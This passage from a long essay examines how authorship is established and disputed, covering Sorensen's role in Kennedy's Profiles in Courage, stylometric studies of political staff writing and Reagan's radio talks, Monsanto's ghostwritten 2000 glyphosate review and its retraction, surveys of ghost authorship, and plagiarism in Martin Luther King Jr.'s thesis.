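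Kennedy's notes were genuine, and they showed that he had some part in the book. But a senator who supervised ghostwriters closely would also have had notes. If, to use invented figures, 95% of senators who wrote their own books had notes like Kennedy's, and 80% of those who supervised a ghostwriter did too, the likelihood ratio in favour of Kennedy as the writer would be 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. Someone who had thought it equally likely that he did or didn't write the book would then put the probability that he did at only 54%.

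Sorensen's affidavit has the same weakness. He worked for Kennedy, admired him and wanted him to become president. He also had money at stake. In his memoir, *Counselor* (2008), he wrote that in May 1957 Kennedy offered him a sum for his work on the book, to be spread over several years. The historian Craig Fehrman puts it at more than $100,000. Sorensen had already accepted this payment when he swore to his limited role seven months later. If 99% of aides in his position would have signed a true denial and 70% a false one, the affidavit adds a ratio of about 1.4. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.7, or a probability of 63%. Even this is too high, because Kennedy's side supplied both pieces of evidence.

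The affidavit's wording is also vague enough that a first draft could count as one of the "other materials" on which Kennedy based the book, so Sorensen may have considered his statement careful rather than false. ABC's retraction is almost no evidence of Kennedy's authorship, because a network facing an expensive lawsuit may retract a true story that it cannot prove.

### What the archive and Sorensen added

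For *Jack: The Struggles of John F. Kennedy* (1980), Herbert Parmet examined the surviving papers and interviewed people close to the project. He concluded that Kennedy had been "an overseer or, more charitably, ... a sponsor and editor" (quoted in McLellan 2010, *Theodore Sorensen and 'Profiles in Courage'*). By his account, a committee did the research, planning and tentative drafts, and Sorensen contributed most of the time and literary craftsmanship.

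The historian Michael Birkner describes the process in more detail in *Ghost's Story*, in the Washington Examiner. Kennedy asked both Sorensen and Jules Davids, a diplomatic historian at Georgetown who had taught Jacqueline Kennedy, to write parts of the book, and paid them both. He tried to write the chapter on Adams himself but got bogged down in detail. He marked up the drafts he received and sent them to other historians, including Allan Nevins of Columbia, who corrected facts and smoothed the prose, believing that Kennedy had written it.

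The Kennedy Library's folders are consistent with this account but don't complete it. JFK Library's *Part 2, Chapter 3* describes a folder containing a letter from Davids to Kennedy, dated 5 March 1955, and Davids's study of Senator Daniel Webster, the subject of that chapter. JFK Library's *Part 3, Chapter 6* lists a carbon typescript of the chapter on Edmund Ross with pencil corrections, but like Carver's typescripts, it doesn't show who composed the sentences. JFK Library's *Bibliography* includes lists of books sent to Kennedy between February and May 1955. These lists support Sorensen's recollection, reported in WNYC's *1956 National Book Awards, Part 2*, that Kennedy sent him instructions from Florida almost daily.

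Sorensen made his fullest admission in *Counselor*. History News Network's *Sorensen Finally Admits Collaborating on JFK's 'Profiles in Courage'* quotes him saying he "did a first draft of most chapters" and reports that he also helped word many sentences. He added that he had probably "privately boasted or indirectly hinted" that he wrote much of the book. But he still denied that he should be credited as its author, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A front-row view of JFK's presidency*. Brookings quotes a passage in which he wrote that, for him, "the obligations of loyalty" outweighed any pressure to reveal other people's secrets.

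Sorensen's admission is better evidence than his affidavit because it contradicts what he had sworn to and what loyalty inclined him to say. It also agrees with Parmet's findings. Birkner thinks Sorensen went further before he died in 2010, and confessed in an interview for his own obituary to being the main author. But the words Birkner quotes, that Sorensen had "played an important role", are milder.

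Historians still disagree about the later stages. Robert Dallek, working in the Kennedy Library, concluded that Kennedy dictated final drafts of chapters from the material he had gathered. If so, Kennedy composed some of the published sentences, though he may have done it by reading Sorensen's aloud with changes. Fredrik Logevall credits Kennedy with the choice of senators, the structure and the themes, and Sorensen wrote that Kennedy worked especially hard on the first and last chapters. Birkner credits the idea for the book to Kennedy, but Fehrman credits it to Sorensen. In Love's terms, Sorensen did most of the executive work on the early drafts and Davids did some of it. Kennedy, Nevins and others revised, but nobody knows how much of the final wording came from Kennedy.

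### What a ghostwriting contract does

Sorensen and Kennedy seem to have settled terms as they went along, whereas professional ghostwriters usually sign a contract before they start. The ghostwriter delivers a text and gives up the rights to it in return for a fee and sometimes a share of the royalties. In *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?* (2026), the literary scholar Emily Hodgson Anderson reports that leading ghostwriters earn fees in the middle six figures, and that J. R. Moehringer supposedly got $1 million for Prince Harry's memoir. The ghostwriter also signs a "warranty of originality", a promise that the text contains no plagiarism.

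Contracts often also include a confidentiality clause, which may forbid the ghostwriter even to admit having done the job. A ghostwriter bound by such a clause will say nothing whether she wrote the whole book or only corrected the punctuation, so her silence is not evidence of either.

Under US copyright law, someone other than the writer can be the legal author of a text, not just the owner of its rights. Section 201(b) of the Copyright Act treats the employer as the author of a "work made for hire", which includes anything an employee writes as part of the job. If a company's press officer writes a speech that the chief executive delivers as her own, the company is the speech's legal author.

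Because a freelance ghostwriter is not an employee, the work counts as made for hire only if both sides agree to this in a signed document and it belongs to one of nine categories, such as translations, parts of films and contributions to collective works. An ordinary memoir is not on the list, so its ghostwriter starts out as the legal author, and the client needs a written assignment of the copyright. A writer can generally cancel an assignment after 35 years but has no such right over a work made for hire.

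The law in force in 1956 also treated an employer as the author of a work made for hire, but Sorensen's position was unusual because he was on the Senate's payroll. The JFK Library notes that documents US officials prepared as part of their official duties are in the public domain, so Sorensen's drafts would be too if drafting *Profiles* had been one of his duties. If he did it as private work for Kennedy, ownership would depend on their agreement. Neither case would show who composed which sentence, and a copyright record that names an employer as author is not evidence that the employer wrote anything.

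### Whether the named author has to choose the words

Birkner reports that when Sorensen died, the historian Richard Bernstein responded to the old question of who wrote the book with "So what?" Bernstein argued that Kennedy had been involved throughout, much as judges supervise the clerks who draft their opinions. On this view, the named author decides what the text should say, approves the wording and answers for it afterwards. Logevall adds that American politicians of the time commonly had a lot of help with books that carried only their own names.

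The defence is strongest for official statements. A judge's opinion has force because the court adopted it, and a citizen reading a senator's position on taxes mainly needs to know that the senator will stand by it. The defence also depends on the named person accepting responsibility, which does not always happen. Anderson gives the example of Kristi Noem, the former secretary of homeland security, who blamed her ghostwriter when her memoir wrongly indicated that she had met the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un. The physician David Agus blamed his ghostwriter for plagiarism in his popular science books. When a client takes credit for a book but blames the ghostwriter for its faults, nobody named on the book is taking responsibility for it.

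Birkner objects that *Profiles* was not a routine political book. Kennedy won the Pulitzer as a biographer, and Birkner doubts that the board would have given him the prize if it had even suspected that he was at best a collaborator. The prize helped Kennedy's reputation as a thinker. He may deserve credit for the book's arguments, but its prose was probably Sorensen's.

People can also object to ghostwriting that is fully disclosed. In February 2023 Vanderbilt University emailed its students about a fatal shooting at another campus, with a note in tiny type that the message paraphrased ChatGPT. Students were offended that the university had not written its own words of sympathy. Ghostwritten condolences are open to the same complaint, because part of their value is the effort of finding the words.

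People sometimes try to answer such doubts by showing that the named author could have done the work. Anderson tells of a nineteenth-century sculptor who went to court over a claim that his assistant had made his sculptures. The judge had him sculpt a bust to prove his skill. Kennedy's Harvard degree and his earlier book, *Why England Slept*, supported his claim in a similar way. Such evidence shows ability but doesn't prove that the person made a particular work.

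### Staff writers under one official name

Where staff have written many texts, stylometry can sometimes separate them. In September 2026 Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, tested this on six collections of political writing and speech. (Their introduction credits Mosteller and Wallace with identifying Hamilton as the writer of the disputed Federalist essays, when in fact they identified Madison.)

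Their main method counts how often each sequence of three characters, including spaces and punctuation, appears in each document. This turns a document into a list of several hundred numbers. A technique called UMAP then draws a flat map in which documents with similar lists lie close together. The program receives no information about who wrote each document. The researchers colour the points by author afterwards and see whether the colours separate.

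To measure the separation they used the silhouette width. For one document, let $a$ be its average distance on the map from other documents by the same writer, and $b$ its average distance from those of the nearest other writer:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A value near 1 means the document lies well within its own writer's work, 0 means it lies on a border, and a negative value means it is closer to another writer's work. They averaged $s$ over the documents of the writers they had coloured.

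The first material was 1,109 reports on American law from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. Each report credited one of 282 analysts as its only author. In a subset of 167 short reports, those by the seven most prolific analysts formed separate groups, with an average width of 0.47. With all formats together, the average width for the eight most prolific analysts was 0.41.

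But analysts specialize. Of Keith Bea's 29 short reports, 27 dealt with disasters and emergency management, so the reports might have been grouped on the map by subject. Iakovlev and Littvay recoloured the same map by official topic and got a width of −0.31, which suggests that they had not been. A better check used 942 reports by 36 analysts who had each written on several topics. Iakovlev and Littvay compared pairs of these reports by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two documents use the character sequences in identical proportions.

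| Pair of reports | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same analyst, different topics | 0.83 |
| Same analyst, same topic | 0.82 |
| Different analysts, same topic | 0.72 |
| Different analysts, different topics | 0.70 |

Sharing an analyst raised the similarity far more than sharing a topic did. Some of this may be due to dates, since the service revised its templates over the decades and an analyst's reports tend to come from one part of a career.

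Format also complicated the result. When long and short reports appeared on the same map, Bea's reports split into two groups, so someone without the names might have counted two writers. Mistaking two writers for one was rarer, because the groups seldom mixed different analysts' work.

The Hungarian case is closer to ghostwriting. Between 2007 and 2013, Máté Szabó, Hungary's ombudsman, issued 886 reports under his name, but each also identified the staff member who had investigated the complaint and drafted the text. On the map, the reports of several of the eight most prolific drafters formed distinct clusters, while those of others were scattered. An analyst who used these reports as samples of Szabó's style would have measured his staff's style instead.

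Subject matter could still explain these groups. Iakovlev and Littvay argue that it cannot, because all the reports are legal texts of the same kind, but the American reports were also of one kind and their writers still specialized. They did rule out sentence length, word length, sentiment and several other simple explanations, none of which closely matched the map.

### Tweets and speeches

Earlier research had found that tweets from an Android phone during Donald Trump's 2016 campaign were usually Trump's own and those from an iPhone were usually his staff's. When Iakovlev and Littvay compared 4,000 tweets, those from the two phones differed only weakly, with a separation width of 0.21. The width fell to 0.09 when they removed web links and to 0.08 when they also removed hashtags. Most of the difference had come from staff posting promotional material, and much of the staff's prose imitated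 Trump's insults and boasts.

Burrows's Delta separated the tweets by phone almost perfectly once the researchers pooled them in blocks of fifty. But the iPhone's share of the account's tweets grew from 2% at the start of the campaign to more than 70% by election day, so some of the difference between the phones may reflect change over time.

They had transcripts of 23 speeches that Trump gave in 2016 and 2017. Videos showed a teleprompter at 14 of them. On the map, these 14 did not overlap with the nine improvised speeches, and they were arranged roughly by how closely Trump had kept to the text. His rally in Fredericksburg, Virginia, where he hardly departed from it, was at one end. The election-eve rally in Grand Rapids, Michigan, where he had a teleprompter but improvised almost everything, was at the other.

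The scripted speeches did not fall into groups that might correspond to individual speechwriters. Iakovlev and Littvay suggest that the writers may have edited one another's drafts into a common style, that each may have supplied too little text, and that Trump's own repetitions and asides hide the differences. With only 14 scripted speeches to divide among several writers, the shortage of text alone might explain this.

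They also tried 466 speeches by Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, and found no stable groups. They attributed this to spoken delivery, heavy editing in the prime minister's office and Hungarian grammar, which spreads a writer's habits over many word endings. The method had worked on the ombudsman's reports, which are also in Hungarian, so grammar alone cannot be the cause. Since nobody knows who drafted Orbán's speeches, it is unclear whether the method failed or a single writer with a steady style wrote them all.

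### Reagan's handwritten drafts

Ronald Reagan's radio talks are a better case, because he left hundreds of drafts. Between 1975 and 1979 he delivered more than a thousand short commentaries. Airoldi, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Who Wrote Ronald Reagan's Radio Addresses?*, had handwritten drafts by Reagan for 679 of them and archival evidence that staff had drafted 39. That left 314 of unknown origin, or 312 after they removed two that were almost entirely quotations.

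They first found what looked like perfect markers, such as the choice between "theatre" and "theater". But typists in two offices had changed Reagan's spelling and punctuation, and Reagan was inconsistent anyway, so the markers said nothing reliable about him. They turned to words and short phrases. One test for choosing them compares the number of times a word occurs in each writer's texts, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

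$$\Delta^2=\frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{x_1+x_2}$$

If the two writers' samples are the same length, a word that one used 30 times and the other 10 times scores 400 ÷ 40, or 10. A word used 21 and 19 times scores 0.1. Chance alone produces an average score of about 1. Despite the symbol, this score is unrelated to Burrows's Delta. They then calculated odds for each talk with the negative binomial model that Mosteller and Wallace had preferred for the Federalist essays.

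The model was correct for about 93% of the 1975 talks and 95% of the later ones when tested on talks of known origin that were not used to train it. The researchers concluded that Reagan had drafted 167 of the 312 uncertain talks and had help with the other 145.

The accuracy figures are less reliable for the staff than for Reagan. The sample of texts by Peter Hannaford, Reagan's main collaborator, contained only 12 radio talks and 30 newspaper columns. One marker of Hannaford's writing was the name "Carter", which Reagan tended to avoid. But 25 of the 30 columns dated from 1977 and 1978, when Jimmy Carter was president, while over a third of Reagan's known drafts dated from 1975 and 1976, before Carter took office.

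After the analysis was complete, one of the researchers, Annelise Anderson, found handwritten drafts of three of the uncertain talks. Airoldi, Fienberg and Skinner (2007) report in *Whose Ideas?* that the model had attributed all three to Reagan, the least clear of them at odds of about 250 to 1. Few authorship studies get a real test like this, but it was a small one. The model had attributed 54% of the uncertain talks to Reagan, so attributing talks to him at random at that rate would have got all three right about 15% of the time. Finding Reagan's drafts also cannot reveal talks that the model wrongly attributed to him.

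Airoldi and colleagues also suggest that Reagan may not have had a scriptwriter as president. That is doubtful, because they counted 145 talks written with help, and the talks date from before his presidency. They also hoped to get closer to verifying his claim that the missile defence programme he announced in 1983 was his own idea. Ten of the uncertain talks that looked like his dealt with nuclear arms, which is evidence that he wrote about the subject in the 1970s. The wording of the talks cannot show whether he had the idea first or heard it from an adviser.

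No comparable set of Kennedy's drafts exists for *Profiles in Courage*. Samples of his writing from after 1953 might contain Sorensen's prose, since Sorensen was writing for him by then, and Kennedy's earlier book, *Why England Slept*, dates from 1940. Sorensen also adapted his writing to Kennedy. In a passage quoted in WNYC's *Ted Sorensen Writes with Affection and Respect for the Kennedy Clan*, he described sitting in the audience day after day to learn "what fits his style".

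*Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions using function words* (2011) runs into the same problem with law clerks, to whom Bernstein compared Sorensen. A justice's opinions may be consistent in style because she writes them herself, edits her clerks closely or has clerks who imitate her well, and the word counts look the same in all three cases. An even style throughout *Profiles* could likewise come from Kennedy's dictation or Sorensen's rewriting.

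## Company ghostwriters: the glyphosate review of 2000

The names on a scientific paper affect whether people believe it, because readers have reason to be wary of a safety study written by the product's maker. In 2000 three scientists who did not work for the chemical company Monsanto published a review that found its weedkiller Roundup safe. Company emails that came out in a lawsuit in 2017 indicated that Monsanto employees had written at least part of the review.

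### The review and its readers

Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro reviewed the evidence on glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, in *Safety evaluation and risk assessment of the herbicide Roundup* (2000), a 49-page paper in the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology. Williams was a pathologist at New York Medical College, Kroes a toxicologist at the University of Utrecht and Munro a toxicologist at the Canadian firm Cantox Health Sciences International. They concluded that under present and expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

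Other writers cited the review heavily. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) gives 614 citations in the Web of Science database. A toxicologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* gives 1,311, probably from a database that covers more publications.

In 2025 Alexander Kaurov of Victoria University of Wellington and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced the review's influence and summarized their results in Undark, in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*. The review was among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate, and the vast majority of papers that cited it did not mention its questionable origins. Health agencies continued to cite it without a caveat after 2017. On Wikipedia, several editors tried to note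 that Monsanto had ghostwritten it, but more senior editors kept the notes out. Editors who defended the source argued that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and had never retracted it.

Accounts differ on how much the review mattered to American regulators. Krimsky and Gillam (2018), in *Roundup litigation discovery documents*, report that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in 2016 when finding glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer. An EPA spokesman later said that the agency had "never relied on this specific article", according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*. Both statements can be true, since an agency can cite a review but base its finding on the original studies.

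### What the emails show

In February 2015 Monsanto expected the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, to classify glyphosate as a possible or probable cause of cancer. In a passage printed by Krimsky and Gillam, William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, discussed with colleagues how to publish a reply. One idea was to hire outside experts only for the disputed topics, while "we ghost-write" the sections on exposure, toxicity and genetic damage. Another was to save money "by us doing the writing" and add the names of outside scientists, who would "just edit & sign their names so to speak". Heydens added: "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

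Monsanto itself handed over the emails, so forgery is not a worry. Heydens had no obvious reason to mislead colleagues about the company's own work, and his sentence damaged Monsanto once it was public. It is therefore better evidence than Theodore Sorensen's affidavit about *Profiles in Courage*, which Sorensen, an interested party, wrote for use in a dispute. But Heydens was recalling events from fifteen years earlier, and he had just described two arrangements, one in which Monsanto would write only some sections. It is therefore unclear whether "that" means the company wrote all of the 2000 review or part of it.

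Emails from 2000 support his account. On 25 May, a month after publication, Lisa Drake, who worked in government affairs at Monsanto, praised seven employees by name for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". In the same email, she called the authors "independent experts" and said that Monsanto planned to use the publication "in the defense of Roundup". Another employee asked whether the people who had worked on the papers could have Roundup polo shirts. Drake was also referring to a companion paper on environmental effects, so her email does not show which of the seven worked on the health review or wrote any of it.

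The plaintiffs' lawyers received millions of pages and had an interest in publicizing the most damaging emails. Other pages might show Williams, Kroes or Munro rewriting drafts or rejecting the company's wording. That would change the estimate of how much Monsanto contributed, but it could hardly show that Monsanto wrote none of the review.

### Why the text could not have shown it

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. The co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, published a retraction notice in late November and told Retraction Watch that he had received no earlier complaints about the review. AFP's *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (2025) reports that critics wrote to the publisher, Elsevier, in 2002 about conflicts of interest at the journal and raised specific concerns about Monsanto.

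Van den Berg wrote that Monsanto employees "may have contributed" to the writing without credit as coauthors, and thought the "lack of clarity regarding which parts" they had written made the integrity of the conclusions uncertain. Nestle (2026) quotes the retraction notice at length in *Journal retracts paper exonerating glyphosate (Roundup) from any harm to humans*.

Reading the review more closely would not have answered this, because company and university toxicologists use the same technical vocabulary and conventions. An analyst could try the sliding-window method that researchers used on *Henry VIII*, but would need samples from each possible writer. There were at least eleven: the three named authors, Drake's seven employees and Douglas Bryant, an associate of Munro's whom the authors thanked for help with the final manuscript.

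The samples might also be unreliable. Williams was an author of three other papers on glyphosate that were corrected in 2018 because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or the company's part in the articles. Anyone who used those papers as samples of Williams's style might have been studying a Monsanto employee's. And if the outside scientists edited company drafts line by line, as Heydens's phrase "edit & sign" suggests, every window would contain several people's words, as in Hildegard's visions after Guibert reworked them.

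Even a clear match in style would be ambiguous, because a review restates other people's studies, and Williams, Kroes and Munro openly relied on Monsanto's unpublished laboratory reports. If the section on cancer in rats closely resembled the prose of one Monsanto toxicologist, the toxicologist might have drafted it, or Williams might have summarized the toxicologist's report and kept much of its phrasing. The word counts could be the same in both cases. They also could not show whether Williams had checked a drafted section against the data before approving it.

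Dated drafts or testimony from the people involved could settle most of this. Williams, the only one of the three authors still alive, did not reply to van den Berg. His silence proves little, as does the silence of a ghostwriter bound by a confidentiality clause.

### Drafting a paper without being its author

Whether Monsanto's scientists should have been on the list of authors is a separate question from whether they wrote any sentences. The most widely known rules in the health sciences come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet all four of these criteria:

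- making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved

Suppose a doctor designs a drug trial, interprets the results, marks up a draft, approves it and accepts responsibility for it. A hired medical writer composes every sentence of that draft from the doctor's tables. Under the committee's rules, the doctor qualifies as an author, but the writer belongs in the acknowledgments because writing assistance alone is not enough. What Love calls executive authorship is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to qualify. A company can pay someone to draft a paper without breaking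 the rules, as long as the paper discloses this and its named authors did the rest.

By Drake's description, Monsanto's staff did more than a hired writer does. Collecting data can meet the first criterion, and writing meets the second. The staff may never have approved the final version or agreed to answer for it, but the committee says that anyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to meet the others. By these rules, Monsanto should have offered authorship to any employee who had both collected data and drafted text. Outside scientists who only edited and signed would fail the first criterion, but nobody has shown that Williams, Kroes and Munro did so little.

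The rules apply only roughly to the 2000 review, because the committee writes for medical journals and a 2004 version had just the first three criteria. The committee also says that an editor should not decide who qualifies as an author, and that the institution where the work was done should investigate if the contributors cannot agree. Van den Berg relied on separate guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which allow an editor to retract a paper after losing confidence in its integrity.

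### Whether Monsanto's help was disclosed

Monsanto has always denied ghostwriting the review. In 2017 its vice president Scott Partridge told KCUR that its scientists had only shared information. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, points to the acknowledgments, where the authors thank Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments and through many other discussions" and name "key personnel" who gave scientific support. The authors also say they had complete access to Monsanto's toxicological information.

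In 2017 the European Food Safety Authority argued that no careful reader in 2000 could have thought the company had kept its distance. In a statement quoted in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, it said that its experts were "under no illusion" about the links between the authors and the industry, and that the reviews in question were two of about 700 references on toxicity to mammals. But the authors disclosed Monsanto's data and advice, not its writing, and thanking people for discussions does not tell readers that those people drafted the text. Van den Berg also wrote that Monsanto "may" have paid the authors without their disclosing it.

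New York Medical College looked into the matter in 2017 and found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its policy against putting one's name to a ghostwritten paper. This counts only slightly in his favour, because the college was judging one of three authors, a headline in Science called its inquiry a "quick review", and the drafts most likely to contain evidence would have been in Monsanto's files.

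### Whether the science was wrong

The fullest defence of the review is *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, an editorial that Christopher Borgert, a toxicology consultant, and 65 others published in EXCLI Journal in July 2026. They call the retraction censorship and want the journal that retracted the review to reverse it. They had submitted the editorial to that journal but withdrew it because van den Berg would accept only a shortened version. Archives of Toxicology then accepted it, but they withdrew it again after delays that they blame on that journal's publisher.

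About half of the 66 list a university, many of them as emeritus professors, including Wolfgang Dekant of Würzburg, Jay Goodman of Michigan State and Keith Solomon of Guelph. Five list the consulting firm Exponent and two list the Dow Chemical Company, with one retiree in each group. Two list the consultancy Ramboll. The manufacturer H.B. Fuller, Shin-Etsu Silicones and the American Cleaning Institute each appear once. Penelope Fenner-Crisp is retired from the EPA, and from 2002 to 2009 Gio Gori edited the journal that has since retracted the review. Ten declare work, payments or legal and regulatory proceedings connected with glyphosate in the past five years, and the other 56 declare nothing.

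Borgert and colleagues' best argument is that van den Berg identified no error in the review's conclusions. His main scientific complaint was that its authors had judged the cancer risk only from Monsanto's unpublished studies and had left out other long-term studies. Borgert and colleagues reply that competitors owned those studies, that Monsanto could not have supplied them, and that this was stated in the review. Van den Berg acknowledges in his notice that the other studies were unpublished and unavailable to the authors. Borgert and colleagues also complain that he did not contact the Monsanto scientists named in the review, or Bryant, who could have described who did what. This criticism is fair, since the inquiry was about authorship, though these people would also have had a stake in the answer.

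They also object that Kaurov and Oreskes have no expertise in toxicology and received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to litigation campaigns against industry. Kaurov declares the funding. Neither point weakens the evidence about who wrote the review, because the emails are Monsanto's own and can be understood without expertise in toxicology. The objections would matter more if Kaurov and Oreskes had claimed to show that glyphosate causes cancer.

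The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in March 2015, citing limited evidence from people and sufficient evidence from animals. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Japan have disagreed. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, correctly told the Science Media Centre that doubts about authorship do not make a paper's results wrong, but a review can reach the right conclusion and still mislead readers about how independent it was.

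Some of the support that Borgert and colleagues cite has the same problem as the review. They call a 2016 paper the work of "four independent expert panels", but its first author is again Gary Williams, and Solomon, Colin Berry and Helmut Greim are among both his coauthors and Borgert's. Williams and his coauthors declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the panels' manuscripts before submission, but Krimsky and Gillam found emails in which Heydens sent edits to a draft and said what should stay and what could go. The regulators' assessments are better support, because the agencies examined the original studies themselves.

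The editorial also cites a 2015 review by Greim and others. David Saltmiras, a Monsanto toxicologist, wrote in a memo of August 2015 that he "ghost wrote" it. The word is odd, because Saltmiras is one of its four named authors. Readers could see that a Monsanto employee had taken part, but not that he would claim to have done the writing. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (June 2026) reported that Taylor & Francis was investigating this review and one from 2013 by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Christian Strupp, one of Greim's coauthors, stands by the 2015 review. Kirkland says that he and Kier had "sole responsibility for the writing and content" of theirs. Heydens mentioned Kier and Kirkland in his 2015 email as names for a future paper, so the email is not evidence that Monsanto wrote their 2013 review.

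Van den Berg has refused to reverse the retraction. Borgert and colleagues disclose that they used AI to turn their summaries of the issues into a rough first draft. The medical editors' rules allow this if the authors disclose it, but forbid listing the AI as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the result.

### How common ghost authors are

The Monsanto emails became public only because people with cancer sued. John Ioannidis, who studies research methods at Stanford, told AFP he was sure there were many such papers, but that they were very hard to find without going deep into litigation. *Ghost Management*, an article about the drug industry, points out that writers, named authors and sponsors all have reasons to keep quiet. The known cases therefore show that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

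Researchers have tried to measure ghostwriting with surveys. They distinguish ghost authors, who contributed substantially to a paper without being named on it, from honorary authors, who are named but did not contribute enough to qualify. A ghost author need not be a ghostwriter, since an unnamed statistician who analysed all the data but wrote nothing would count.

For *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* (1998), Annette Flanagin and colleagues surveyed corresponding authors whose articles appeared in 1996. Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues did the same for articles from 2008 in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (2011). A later survey of social scientists, *And the credit goes to …*, applied the medical editors' criteria to the tasks each contributor had performed.

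| Survey | Articles | Replies | With ghost authors | With honorary authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prevalence of articles with honorary authors and ghost authors* | Six medical journals, 1996 | 809 of 1,179 | 11% | 19% |
| Wislar and colleagues | Six medical journals, 2008 | 630 of 896 | 7.9% | 17.6% |
| *And the credit goes to …* | Social science papers | About 1,880 papers | 3.4% | 43% |

Wislar and colleagues report a significant fall in ghost authorship between 1996 and 2008. Part of the fall may come from the choice of journals, because only three of the six were in both surveys, and the earlier survey included smaller journals that publish supplements.

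In the 2008 survey, 49 of the 622 authors who answered the question about ghost authors reported one, but nobody answered it for the other 274 articles in the sample. If none of those articles had a ghost author, the true rate was 5%, and if all of them did, it was 36%. Both figures assume that everyone who answered was truthful, but a corresponding author who had signed a company's draft would have had to admit it. The researchers offered anonymity to encourage honesty, according to Science News' *Ghost authors remain a chronic problem*. A survey that included the glyphosate review would have sent the question to one of its three named authors.

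The wording of the question matters just as much. Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024), in *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, combined 19 surveys about honorary authors. When researchers were simply asked whether a coauthor had done too little to deserve the credit, 26% said yes. When the question referred them to the medical editors' criteria, 18% did. When they instead listed what each coauthor had done, and the surveyors compared the list with the criteria, the figure was 51%. Many researchers evidently do not recognize when the criteria have been breached. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rated the quality of every result low or critically low, and in all but two of the surveys fewer than half of the people approached replied.

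A better method is to compare a paper with documents written before it. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) compared the confidential plans of 44 industry trials, approved by ethics committees in Copenhagen in 1994 and 1995, with the published reports. In 33 of the 44 trials (75%), someone who had written the plan, analysed the data or written the paper was neither listed as an author nor thanked in the report. Five plans named their writers, all of them company employees. None of these five people appeared in the published reports, although one plan had promised that its writer would be an author.

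The 75% covers ghost authors of all kinds, not only ghostwriters, and in 31 of the trials the missing people were statisticians. It is probably too low for that broader group, because the plans seldom identified anyone else who had worked on the trial. The sample covered only trials that companies had started, where hidden help is more likely than in medical journals as a whole. Gøtzsche and colleagues also cite a report that the editing history had been deleted from files before they were submitted to a journal, which would remove the best evidence of who drafted the paper.

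## Copied and bought student work

A university degree certifies what its holder can do, so universities have more reason than publishers to care who wrote a text. Some students copy existing text. Others pay or ask someone to write something new for them, which researchers call contract cheating. An investigator can prove copying by finding the source, but this method doesn't work for contract cheating because the text is new.

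### How researchers found the copying in King's thesis

Martin Luther King Jr. received a doctorate in theology from Boston University in June 1955. His thesis compared how the theologians Paul Tillich and Henry Nelson Wieman conceived of God. In 1984 the King Center in Atlanta started a project to publish his papers, and his widow, Coretta Scott King, chose the Stanford historian Clayborne Carson to direct it.

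The researchers came across the plagiarism while annotating the thesis. The Los Angeles Times' *The Paper Chase* (1990) describes how Tom Jackson, a graduate student, began the work in June 1988. He checked each footnote, starting at page 1, against the work it cited, and grew suspicious when he saw how carelessly King used quotation marks. Other students and editors joined him, and after about 18 months Carson took the findings to the project's advisory board, which Coretta King chaired. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in the United States in November 1990.

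One important source for King's thesis was another Boston University thesis on Tillich, which Jack Boozer completed in 1952. The King Institute's *Table of Contents and Headnote*, which introduces King's thesis, reports that King called Boozer's work "very fine" in his opening chapter and cited it only twice after that. King's supervisor, Harold DeWolf, had read Boozer's thesis three years before he read King's, but did not notice the copying. The second reader, Paul Schilling, noticed two faulty citations and thought they were isolated mistakes.

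Boston University appointed four scholars to investigate, three of them its own professors. In October 1991 they reported "no question" that King had plagiarized. Deseret News' *King's plagiarism shouldn't taint his rights reputation, panelists agree* (1991) quotes their finding that he had used material from sources "not explicitly credited in notes, or mistakenly credited", or credited only at some distance from the copied words. The scholars relied partly on a computer study by Carson's team. According to Los Angeles Times' *King's Doctorate Upheld Despite Plagiarisms*, the study found almost no improper borrowing in one chapter but found it in more than half of the sentences in another.

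The committee advised against revoking the doctorate because it judged that the thesis still made "an intelligent contribution to scholarship", and that there was no accepted academic practice of taking a degree from a dead man who could not defend himself. Boston University put a letter describing the plagiarism with the library's copy of the thesis. Ralph Luker, an editor on the King project, reports in *On Martin Luther King's Plagiarism* (2004) that the historian Garry Wills thought the university should have revoked the degree. Luker thinks that white professors in the North may have overrated King's work, but admits that there is probably no way to prove it. Schilling denied that King had received special treatment.

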